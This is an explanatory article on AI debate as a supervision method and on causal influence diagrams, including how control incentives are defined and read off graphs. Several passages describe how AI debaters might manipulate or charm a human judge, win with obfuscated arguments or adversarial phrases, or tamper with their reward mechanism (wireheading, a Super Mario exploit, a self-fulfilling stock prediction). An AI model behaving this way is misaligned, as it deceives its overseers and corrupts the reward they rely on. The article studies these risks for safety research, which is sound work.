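# Control incentives on the judge's verdict in influence-diagram models of AI debate

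## What are AI debate and causal influence diagrams?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects that marks which variables an agent decides and which it tries to maximize. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent would gain by influencing part of its environment.

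In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) represented AI debate as a causal influence diagram. In the diagram, the debaters' statements influence the judge's verdict, which influences the debaters' rewards. A debater can earn reward only through the verdict. It is not obvious whether this gives the debater a reason to tell the truth, to manipulate the judge, or both.

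### The debate game

Three researchers then at OpenAI proposed the method: Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their simplest version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
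5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

The transcript is everything the debaters have said that the judge can read, and the verdict is the judge's choice of winner. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward depends only on the verdict, so truth affects the game only through the judge's effort to follow that instruction.

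Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, to see whether the honest debater wins. After training, a user can stop after step 2 and take an answer without a debate, because the purpose of the debates was to supply the training reward.

AI debate is meant for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor easily evaluate. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling images. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise success. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the harder example of asking a system for the best way to solve climate change, when the user wants a healthy climate in 100 years. Following the advice for a century before giving the reward would be too slow for training, and bad advice would do damage in the meantime.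 A judge can reach a verdict on a debate about the advice straight away.

The verdict's usefulness depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, two debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change at every step, and it settles only when one side has no argument left that would change it. The judge sees only the transcript, which is one path through the full tree of arguments about beaches, temperatures and flights. That path is evidence about the whole tree because each debater had an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. For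 the same reason, a debater may not change its answer midway. If Alice drops Alaska for Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

In a cleaner example, the judge is a fast algorithm instead of a human. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number $x$, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie below $x/2$, which fixes a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it in the same way, Bob points again, and so on until the range holds a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If $x$ is $n$ bits long, the range starts with about $2^n$ numbers, but the debate takes only about $n$ rounds. Alice's best move is to give the true total at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

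Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. With optimal debaters, a judge that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a power of the question's length) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the same judge checks one unopposed answer, it can settle only problems in NP, a class that PSPACE contains and that most computer scientists believe is smaller. They offer the theorem only as an analogy for human judges.

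The analogy can fail in several places. The prime-counting game works because Bob can always find the false half. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano identified the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which the dishonest side builds a long, complicated chain of argument and the honest side has no short rebuttal (as summarised in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the original theory also assumed an honest strategy able to simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest strategy needs only a polynomial number of steps, and which also cover systems that behave randomly.

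People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply could correct a false belief that the judge held before the debate. They think optimal debaters would likely learn to influence this bias, and that this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

Their own small experiment showed signs of both outcomes. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player each committed to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute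 this to a rule that let players reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while results for weaker AI judges were mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports gains from using debate to train models, with an AI model as the judge. These results show how particular judges and debaters behaved. To study what the rules of debate encourage in general, researchers need a description of the rules that doesn't depend on a particular judge.

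### Building a causal influence diagram

Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s, mostly to help people make good decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead take the agent's objective as known and use the diagram to predict what the agent will do. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows must also reflect real causes and effects.

A small example comes from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A machine learning system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its objective is the person's fitness. The right amount depends on how physically active the person is. The system cannot measure activity and has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has four nodes, one for each variable:

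- *Physical activity* and *step count* are chance nodes, variables that the system does not choose.
- *Calorie intake* is a decision node, usually a rectangle.
- *Fitness* is a utility node, a number that the system tries to make as large as possible. Some papers draw it as an octagon, others as a diamond.

Four arrows connect them:

physical activity → step count ⇢ calorie intake → fitness

physical activity → fitness

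A solid arrow means that one variable causally influences another, which can be tested by imagining an intervention on the first and checking whether the second would change. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a garden sprinkler in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. Turning the sprinkler on today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow doesn't affect the sprinkler today, so the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass. By the same test, an arrow runs from activity to step count but not back, since shaking the tracker adds steps without making anyone more active.

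The dotted arrow into the decision is an information link, which shows what the system knows when it chooses. Here it knows the step count but not the physical activity itself, because no link runs from physical activity to the decision. Missing arrows also matter. For instance, this diagram rules out the recommendation changing the step count. The diagram also has no loops, so the system cannot base its recommendation on the fitness that results from it.

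A directed path is a route through the diagram that follows the arrows forwards. Physical activity has two such paths to fitness, one direct and one through the step count and the recommendation. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues say that a diagram should have a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X *could* affect Y.

What the system does with its information is its policy, a rule that gives a decision, or a probability for each possible decision, for everything it might observe. "Recommend a large intake after many steps and a small one after few" is a policy. Each policy $\pi$ has an expected utility, the average total of the utility nodes when the system follows it:

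$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{U} U \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher $V^{\pi}$. Real systems are rarely optimal, and many receive no reward at all after training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues accept that the utility is then "a kind of fiction". They argue that a trained system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so treating it as a maximiser still predicts its behaviour. This is plausible if the system is capable, but less so otherwise.

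### One graph, two opposite best decisions

The fitness tracker diagram does not specify how many steps an active day produces or how a large intake affects fitness. Those details are in the parameterisation, which gives each chance and utility node a set of possible values and a probability for each value given the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The decision node gets no probabilities, because the policy supplies them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use functions instead of probabilities, so that each chance and utility node is determined by its parents and a random input of its own, but they divide the graph from the parameterisation in the same way.

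Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give no numbers for the tracker, so the ones here are invented. The person is active on half of all days. Intake is either large or small, and fitness is 1 when a large intake falls on an active day or a small intake falls on an inactive day, and 0 otherwise. The tracker shows either many steps or few, and $p$ is the probability that it matches the day, with many steps for an active day and few for an inactive one. A system that recommends a large intake after many steps and a small one after few has an expected utility of $p$. Doing the opposite gives $1-p$, and ignoring the step count gives $1/2$.

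One person walks for exercise, and the tracker matches the day with probability 0.8. Another cycles, which the tracker barely registers, and strolls around town on rest days, so the tracker matches the day with probability 0.2.

| Policy | Expected utility, walker | Expected utility, cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Large intake after many steps, small after few | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Small intake after many steps, large after few | 0.2 | 0.8 |
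| Same intake whatever the step count | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same graph describes both people, but after a day of many steps, the best recommendation is a large intake for the walker and a small one for the cyclist. If $p$ were exactly 0.5, the step count would be useless and every policy would do equally well, but the graph would still contain the arrow from activity to step count. An arrow shows only that one variable may influence another, not whether it does, how strongly, or whether the influence is positive or negative. Unlike ordinary causal influence diagrams, the networks in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (posted online in 2013) mark each influence as positive or negative, which alone would separate the walker from the cyclist.

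People accept this loss because they often know the rough structure but not the numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that a graph without numbers is in many cases enough to infer important aspects of an agent's incentives. However, a graph may permit an incentive that the actual probabilities do not produce, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

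In a diagram of debate, it is safe to draw an arrow from the debaters' statements to the verdict, even though nobody can write down the probability that a given judge will side with a given debater after a given transcript. The arrow is the same whether the judge tends to be persuaded by true statements or prefers comfortable false ones, but a debater's best policy could differ sharply between those two judges.

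## What did the 2019 DeepMind paper draw, and what did it claim?

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues published their paper in June 2019. It uses thirteen diagrams to put several proposals for safe AI into one notation so that readers can compare them. It covers debate in one diagram and three short paragraphs.

### The nodes and arrows

In the paper, the debaters are "QA-systems" (question-answering systems), the judge is the user who asked the question, and the verdict is the user's judgment. The diagram has four kinds of node:

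| Node | Role | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | chance node | the user's question |
| $A_i^k$ | decision of system $k$ | the $i$th statement by system $k$, where $k$ is 1 or 2 |
| $J$ | chance node | the user's judgment |
| $R^k$ | utility of system $k$ | the reward that system $k$ receives |

$A_2^1$ is the second statement by system 1. Red marks the decisions and utilities of system 1, and green marks those of system 2. Each system tries to maximise only the reward in its own colour. $Q$ and $J$ belong to neither system.

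The text describes the nodes but does not list the arrows. The ones below are an inference from the debate procedure:

- $Q$ ⇢ every statement, because both systems see the question.
- Earlier statements ⇢ later statements, because each system can reply to what the other has said.
- $Q$ and every statement → $J$, because the judge reads the question and the transcript.
- $J$ → $R^1$ and $J$ → $R^2$, because the judgment settles both rewards.

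No arrow runs from $J$ back to a statement, since the judge decides after the debate has ended. There is also no arrow directly from a statement to a reward, though the diagram would need one if developers deducted points for long-winded statements.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues write that both systems make their own proposals and can argue for them afterwards. This description doesn't settle whether system 2 sees system 1's proposal before making its own. There is a link from $A_1^1$ to $A_1^2$ if it does, but not if the systems answer at the same moment.

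The arrows also determine how the probability of a whole debate breaks into parts. Write $a$ for the full transcript, $\pi^k$ for the policy of system $k$, and $h_i^k$ for the statements that system $k$ has seen before its $i$th turn. Then

$$P(q, a, j) = P(q)\;\prod_{i,k} \pi^k\!\left(a_i^k \mid q, h_i^k\right)\; P(j \mid q, a)$$

The first factor describes which questions users ask. The product describes how the two systems argue, and training changes only this part. The last factor describes the judge. If the winner receives 1 and the loser 0, then system 1's expected reward after a given transcript is $P(J = 1 \mid q, a)$, the probability that the judge picks it. (Subtracting ½ from each reward makes the game zero-sum without changing either system's best policy.) The parameterisation, rather than the graph, specifies that one system's gain is the other's loss. The same graph could describe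 a judge who rewarded both systems for a good debate.

### What the paper claims about debate

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues summarise the reward rule as "The system who manages to convince the user gets rewarded". The other system gets no reward.

The 2019 wording describes what earns the reward, whereas the instruction that Irving and colleagues suggested giving the judge describes what the judge should look for. The two are compatible, and Irving and colleagues also wrote of agents competing "to convince" the classifier in their digit experiment. But a debater that convinces the judge with a falsehood fails by the standard in the instruction and succeeds by the 2019 wording. The instruction has no node or arrow of its own in the diagram, so any effect it has is inside $P(j \mid q, a)$.

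The paper claims that debate lets developers give out the reward without waiting to see how the advice turns out, and that it gives the user "a powerful way to poke holes in any suggested answer". It also concedes that the winning answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

The diagram supports the first claim directly, because the reward depends on the judgment and on no later event. It supports the second only in part. The information links between statements allow each system to read its opponent's argument and look for flaws in it, but they don't show whether it will find one or whether pointing it out will sway the judge. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

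The 2019 paper never tests whether a debater has an incentive to influence $J$, although a page earlier it discusses this kind of incentive in another system. That system predicts stock prices, and traders act on its predictions before anyone checks them. Suppose it predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then gets full reward for its accuracy. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues conclude from the diagram of this setup that the system has "both incentive and ability to affect the world state". They also mention a design, the counterfactual oracle, that removes the incentive by cutting the path from the answer to the reward.

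The two paths have the same shape:

prediction → world state → reward

statement → judgment → reward

But a price forecast is supposed to leave the price alone, so any influence on the world state is a fault, whereas a debater's statements are supposed to influence the judge, since the debate would otherwise be pointless. This may be why the paper treats the first path as a problem and doesn't comment on the second, though it doesn't explain the difference. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had already published formal tests for incentives in a companion paper in February 2019. Readers of the debate diagram therefore have to work out any result about the incentive on $J$ themselves.

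Later work took a similar step for other systems that learn from human approval. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* considers a recommender system that can increase engagement by changing its users' moods and preferences. In a causal model of this situation, the system may have an "instrumental control incentive" (roughly, a reason to influence something as a means to reward) to manipulate those preferences. This incentive applies to users' preferences rather than to a judge's verdict on a debate.

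### What a single node for the judge hides

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that someone drawing an accurate diagram must still choose which parts of the system count as agents, how finely to divide the variables, and which variables to leave out. In the debate diagram, all three choices affect the judge.

Humans have larger roles elsewhere in the same paper. In its diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the human is an agent who makes decisions and works with an AI system towards a shared goal that only the human knows. In the debate diagram, the human is a chance node that responds to each transcript with fixed probabilities. A judge drawn as an agent would have a policy and a utility, such as 1 for picking the correct answer and 0 otherwise. That judge could adapt by, for example, starting to distrust statistics after noticing that dishonest debaters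 like to quote long strings of them, and the debaters would have to take that into account.

How much the simplification matters depends on who is judging. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* builds its judge around a language model that turns each transcript into zero-sum rewards, because reinforcement learning needs a fast judge that works at scale. A chance node describes that model well if developers leave it unchanged during training. It describes a person less well if they judge hundreds of debates and learn from them.

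How a diagram divides the world into variables can determine which incentives it shows, as the paper's treatment of ordinary reinforcement learning illustrates. In the paper's first diagram, a single node at each time step represents the state of the environment, and the reward depends on that state through a fixed function. But a physical machine computes the reward, and a capable agent might be able to alter that machine. A later diagram gives the reward function its own node, so a reader can see that the agent could gain reward by changing the reward function instead of doing its task, which researchers sometimes call wireheading. The first diagram could include the machine in the state, but it would not distinguish tampering with the machine from any other action.

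$J$ is coarse in the same way. Suppose that, before voting, the judge is either convinced by the evidence for system 1's answer or not, and call this state $b$. The probability of a verdict is then an average over the two possibilities:

$$P(j \mid q, a) = \sum_b P(b \mid q, a)\,P(j \mid b, q, a)$$

Here are two judges reading the same transcript, with invented numbers:

| | First judge | Second judge |
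|---|---|---|
| Probability that the evidence convinces the judge | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a vote for system 1 if convinced | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a vote for system 1 if not convinced | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Overall probability of a vote for system 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Most of the first judge's votes for system 1 come from being convinced (0.54 out of 0.66), while most of the second judge's come from something else, perhaps a fluent style (0.48 out of 0.66). System 1's expected reward is the same with either judge, so a modeller who wants only to predict rewards can leave $b$ out. Statisticians call this marginalising out a variable, and Everitt, Kumar and colleagues do it with the learned reward model in another of their diagrams. But a modeller who wants to know whether debaters gain by convincing the judge or by charming them needs the middle rows of the table, which the single node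 $J$ merges.

The diagram also has no node for the correct answer. One could reasonably leave it out because the procedure never uses it and some questions may not have a correct answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists three questions that people might ask debaters: the solution to a system of equations, where to have dinner today, and which of two immigration policies is better for society. The first clearly has a correct answer, but the answer to the third may depend on what the person asking values.

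A causal influence diagram can contain variables that nobody in the system observes. For reward modelling, in which a system learns its reward from human feedback, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues include a node for human preferences that the system cannot see. They explain that this node can't be marginalised out, because it makes separate pieces of feedback correlate even though none of them causes another. In a debate, the correct answer could similarly make what the debaters know correlate with what the judge already believes, if it influenced both.

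The diagram has no node for the truth, so it looks the same whether the right or the wrong answer wins. The warning that the winner may be wrong appears only in the text, and showing it in the graph would require adding a truth variable. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, which appeared five months after the DeepMind paper, starts from the facts about the world. In its "feature debates", the debaters may make statements only about elementary features of the world, which makes it possible to ask when debate tracks the truth. The cases it analyses include debates with independent pieces of evidence and debates in which the judge can take in only a limited amount of information.

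Even a more detailed diagram would leave out the size of each effect, as the fitness tracker diagram did. Carey, who helped develop these methods, concedes in the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) that tests based on the graph can address only whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. Carey adds that the behaviour people care about may depend on precisely how one variable responds to another.

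### Treating the debaters as agents

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues justify treating trained systems as reward maximisers by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals and acted on them. The system doesn't need to physically store a goal, as long as the predictions are good. The researchers think this approach already works for present-day systems and expect it to work increasingly well for more advanced ones.

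They also assume that the agent "knows" the framework it is in, because either someone designed it for that framework or earlier training prepared it. For a debater, this includes knowing how the judge tends to respond. A real debater starts with only a rough idea of how the judge responds and improves it over many training debates.

The researchers name several problems that the stance tends to obscure. One is bounded rationality, the limits on what a system can work out. The diagram shows that a debater *may* reply to its opponent's last statement, but a debater that cannot find the flaw in a long argument cannot use its reply to point it out. Another is adversarial inputs, which exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect system. Debate is unusually exposed to these because two systems are trained to search for statements that will sway one judge. The diagram can accommodate a nonsensical phrase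 that wins every debate, because $P(j \mid q, a)$ may take any values. But the phrase would reach the judge along the same arrow as a sound argument, so the diagram would not draw attention to it.

### Objections from readers

The researchers also posted the paper to an online forum and asked whether readers found the diagrams accurate and helpful. One reader replied that each box stands for a complicated function, and that the contents of the boxes usually carry far more information about an AI system than the connections between them. Different ways of dividing a system into boxes can also make two diagrams hard to compare. The reader added that if people need the text to understand a diagram, the text may be the better tool.

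The researchers agreed that how much to pack into each node is a matter of judgment, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes. They aimed to focus on the key dynamics of each proposal. When two diagrams were hard to compare, they thought it was often because the proposals themselves were specified at different levels of detail. They thought other kinds of diagram could also be worth using, but pointed out that causal influence diagrams have a precise mathematical meaning, which they had found hard to give to diagrams of information flow.

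The objection is strong for debate, because nearly everything that decides whether the method works is inside the box marked $J$. But the connections still establish some things without our knowing how the judge works, such as that each debater can earn a reward only through the verdict.

Another reader challenged the claim that a trained system acts as if it were maximising its training reward. The reader argued that even perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal from its behaviour, would often recover a goal that differs from that reward. The researchers called this a fair point and said they should probably weaken the claim.

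For debate, then, an incentive in the diagram is evidence about what training rewards, and weaker evidence about what a debater will do after training. Suppose a debater wins most of its training debates by citing famous experts. It may have learned to do whatever persuades the judge, or it may just have learned to cite famous experts. It would behave the same way throughout training in either case, and the difference would show only when it met a judge who was not impressed by famous experts.

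## How is a control incentive defined and read off a graph?

A debater gains when the verdict goes its way, and it can influence the verdict by what it says. The first formal definition of an incentive to influence a variable, from 2019, required only that the agent would gain from influencing it. A 2020 definition added that the agent's decision must be able to change the variable. Both definitions can be tested using only the diagram.

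### What an agent would change if it could

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues began with a hypothetical power. Suppose that an agent, besides making its decision, could choose how one other variable $X$ behaves. It would replace the probabilities of $X$ given its parents, $P(x \mid \mathbf{pa}_X)$, with probabilities of its own choosing, $c^X(x \mid \mathbf{pa}_X)$, and leave the rest of the model alone. Researchers on causality call this a soft intervention. The agent has an *intervention incentive* on $X$ if the extra power raises the best expected utility it can reach:

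$$\max_{\pi,\,c^X} V^{\pi,\,c^X} \;>\; \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}$$

On the left, the agent chooses both a policy and an intervention, while on the right it chooses only a policy. Decision analysts already called the agent's gain the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman, whom Everitt, Ortega and colleagues quote, describe it as the most that someone should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable.

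For the calorie recommender and the walker, whose tracker matches the day with probability 0.8, the system's best expected utility is 0.8. If the system could make the step count match the day every time, this would rise to 1, so it has an intervention incentive on the step count. The intervention has to be soft, because fixing the step count at "many" every day would destroy the information in it and leave the system with an expected utility of 0.5. The system would also gain from controlling physical activity, since it could make the person active every day, always recommend a large intake, and again reach 1.

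A variable can have a directed path to utility and still not be worth controlling. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues add an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone and which the system also sees. This creates a directed path from the estimate, through the recommendation, to fitness. But a system that knows the step count learns nothing more from the estimate, so it gains nothing by controlling it. They therefore delete the information links from observations that cannot improve the decision, and call what remains the reduced graph. Their theorem says that at least one parameterisation of a graph has an intervention incentive on $X$ if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Correlation with utility is not enough, since exercise dirties gym clothes but dirtying them some other way doesn't improve fitness.

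### Outcomes the agent cannot bring about

The recommender has an intervention incentive on physical activity although no arrow runs from its recommendation to the person's activity. The 2019 paper accepts this, comparing it to how "we may wish that gravity was less strong" although there is not much anyone can do about it. The paper avoids the term "control incentive" on the grounds that an incentive to control something should predict behaviour and so should apply only to variables the agent can influence.

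They still saw a use for the broader concept, the intervention incentive, because a diagram is only an approximation. In Super Mario, the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward. A diagram of the game as its designers intended it would leave out the path from the moves to the reward mechanism. An intervention incentive on that mechanism would at least be a sign that it needs protection.

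Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that the definition overstates the incentives behind an agent's decisions. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, so it has an intervention incentive on resignation even when none of its moves could cause it. We can't use that incentive to predict which move the program will make. Carey and colleagues kept the condition that $X$ must matter to the agent's utility, and added that the agent must be able to affect $X$ through its decision.

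### A lecturer decides whether to go online

To combine the two conditions, Carey and colleagues use a hypothetical inside another hypothetical. Their example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The format affects the test score both directly and through attendance:

format → attendance → test score

format → test score

They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. 80% of the class attends when the lecture is in person, and 50% when it is online. The average score is 40, plus half a point for each percentage point of attendance, plus 10 points if the lecture is online, because students can replay it.

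| Format | Attendance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 80% | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Online | 50% | 40 + 25 + 10 = 75 |

The lecturer should teach in person. To find how much of the difference in score is due to attendance, we need the score of an in-person lecture with the attendance of an online one. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be total utility (here, the score), $X$ attendance and $d$ the alternative decision, going online.

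1. $\mathcal{U}_x$ is the score if something sets attendance to $x$ and leaves the format as it is. For the in-person lecture, it is $40 + x/2$.
2. $X_d$ is the attendance that would result from decision $d$. For going online, it is 50.
3. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ puts the attendance from step 2 into the formula from step 1, which gives $40 + 25 = 65$.

Going online lowers the score by 5 points overall. The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ separates this into 15 points lost through lower attendance and 10 gained through replays. No real lecture would produce the score of 65, because it combines one format with the other format's attendance.

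Chance events have to match across the two hypotheticals. Suppose a flu outbreak occurs with probability 0.1 and lowers attendance by 20 percentage points in either format. If there is an outbreak when we work out $X_d$, there must also be one when we work out the score. This is why the 2020 and 2021 papers make each variable a function of its parents and a random input. If $\varepsilon$ stands for all the random inputs together, then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon)$, where $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$. An outbreak lowers the score by 10 points in either case, so the expected score of the in-person lecture is 79 and the expected value of the nested counterfactual is 64.

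### The definition

Carey and colleagues say that there is a *control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ with positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\right] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\right]$$

The context is whatever the agent knows when it decides. The definition requires that, in some context, the agent's expected utility would change if $X$ behaved as though the agent had decided differently while everything else followed the actual decision. This must hold for every optimal policy, because if one optimal policy did not depend on $X$ in this way, the agent could follow that policy and would have no need to control $X$.

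The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance because the two sides of the condition differ (64 and 79). The lecturer has no control incentive on the flu, because the format doesn't affect whether there is an outbreak, so $X_d = X$ and both sides equal 79. But the lecturer does have an intervention incentive on the flu, because an outside intervention that prevented outbreaks would raise the expected score from 79 to 80.

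The definition uses "not equal" rather than "less than", so an effect on $X$ that lowers utility also counts. Suppose a second lecturer's students gain 20 points from replays instead of 10, and there is no flu. The score is then 85 online and 80 in person, so this lecturer goes online despite the lower attendance. If the online lecture had in-person attendance, the score would be 100. Since 100 is not 85, this lecturer also has a control incentive on attendance, even though going online reduces it. A control incentive on $X$ therefore means that the decision affects utility through $X$, not that the agent chose the decision for the sake of that effect.

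In the 2024 thesis, Carey compares control incentives with formal definitions of intent, which can distinguish the two lecturers. Under one definition, an agent intends to influence $X$ if some worse policy would have done at least as well with $X$ at the value it takes under the chosen policy. For the first lecturer, teaching online with in-person attendance would score 90, more than the chosen policy's 80, so this lecturer teaches in person in order to keep attendance up. For the second, teaching in person with online attendance would score only 65, less than the chosen policy's 85, so this lecturer does not intend the low attendance. Carey proves that intent has the same graphical condition as a control incentive, so the graph cannot show this difference.

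Side effects don't count either. Suppose teaching in person also fills the car park, and parking has no effect on test scores. Then there is no control incentive on the car park, even though every optimal policy fills it. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a lecturer who wants a full hall will fill the car park about as reliably as one who is paid for each parked car. Carey later defined a broader "impact incentive" that includes predictable side effects.

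### The 2021 version and its new name

Everitt, Carey and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2021 and renamed both concepts. The intervention incentive became "value of control", an older term from decision analysis, and the control incentive became the "instrumental control incentive". In a post about the changes, they explain that the longer name emphasises control as an instrumental goal rather than a side effect.

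The 2021 definition also differs slightly in form. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ *in a context* $\mathbf{pa}^D$ if, for all optimal policies $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]$$

The formula does not specify $d$. Following the 2020 definition, we can read it as requiring the inequality for at least one alternative decision. With one decision, the two definitions agree, even though the 2020 definition allowed a different context for each optimal policy and this one fixes a single context for all of them. To see why, suppose that no single context worked for all optimal policies. Then in each context, some optimal policy would make a choice for which the two sides are equal. Combining these choices would give a policy that is still optimal and has equal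 sides in every context, so there would be no incentive under the 2020 definition either.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

The 2020 and 2021 papers prove the same theorem. A graph with a single decision $D$ admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

Each dashed arrow stands for a directed path of any length. A graph "admits" the incentive if at least one parameterisation of the graph has it. Unlike the 2019 test, this one doesn't require deleting useless information links first, because the diagram has no loops and so a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it through an observation.

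Carey and colleagues also consider a fuller diagram of the lecturer's situation. Student illness and the number of graduate students in the class both affect attendance. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students, and has also seen the reviews of a recent paper, which have nothing to do with the class. The two tests give these results:

| Variable | Admits an intervention incentive | Admits a control incentive |
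|---|---|---|
| Attendance | yes | yes |
| Test score | yes | yes |
| Student illness | yes | no |
| Number of graduate students | yes | no |
| Paper reviews | no | no |

The number of graduate students may still affect what the lecturer decides, which is a matter of response incentives.

### Why the test works

The "only if" half of the theorem is its soundness, meaning that there is no incentive if no directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In that case, either there is no directed path from the decision to $X$, or there is none from $X$ to a utility node.

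- If no path runs from $D$ to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d = X$. This is the case for the flu.
- If no path runs from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ cannot change utility, so $\mathcal{U}_x = \mathcal{U}$ for every $x$. This is the case for the car park.

In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$, whatever the random inputs, so the two expectations in the definition are equal. This holds for any parameter values and any policy, optimal or not, which makes a negative result strong.

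The "if" half is completeness: wherever there is a path, some parameterisation has the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove it by building one. Label the nodes along the path

$$D = Z_0 \to Z_1 \to \dots \to Z_n = U$$

with $X$ somewhere among them. Let every node on the path be 0 or 1, and let each one after the decision copy the node before it. Set every variable off the path to 0. The agent's choice then passes unchanged down the path, so $U = D$ and the only optimal policy is to choose 1, for a utility of 1. Now let $X$ behave as though the agent had chosen 0. $X$ becomes 0, the nodes after it copy the 0, and utility falls to 0. Since 0 is not 1, there is a control incentive on $X$.

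For the lecturer, this means a world in which everyone attends if the lecture is in person and nobody attends if it is online, the score is 1 with a full hall and 0 with an empty one, and replays are useless. The construction can ignore the direct arrow from format to score because an arrow allows an influence but doesn't require one.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had used the same copying idea for intervention incentives. They let $X$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability and copied its value to the utility, so that forcing $X$ to 1 raises expected utility from ½ to 1. They needed another construction when the path from $X$ runs through the decision, because $X$ may then be valuable only as information. In that construction, the agent has to match a hidden coin toss, and one of the clues it needs is uninformative without an intervention on $X$.

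Completeness means that no other test using only the graph can rule out a control incentive for more variables without being wrong for some parameterisation.

### What a path does not settle

The completeness proof needs only one parameterisation, which may not resemble the real situation. Suppose test scores suffer only when attendance falls below 20%. The format still changes attendance, and attendance can still change the score, so the path remains in the graph. But attendance never falls that low under either format, even with the flu, so the lecturer has no control incentive on attendance.

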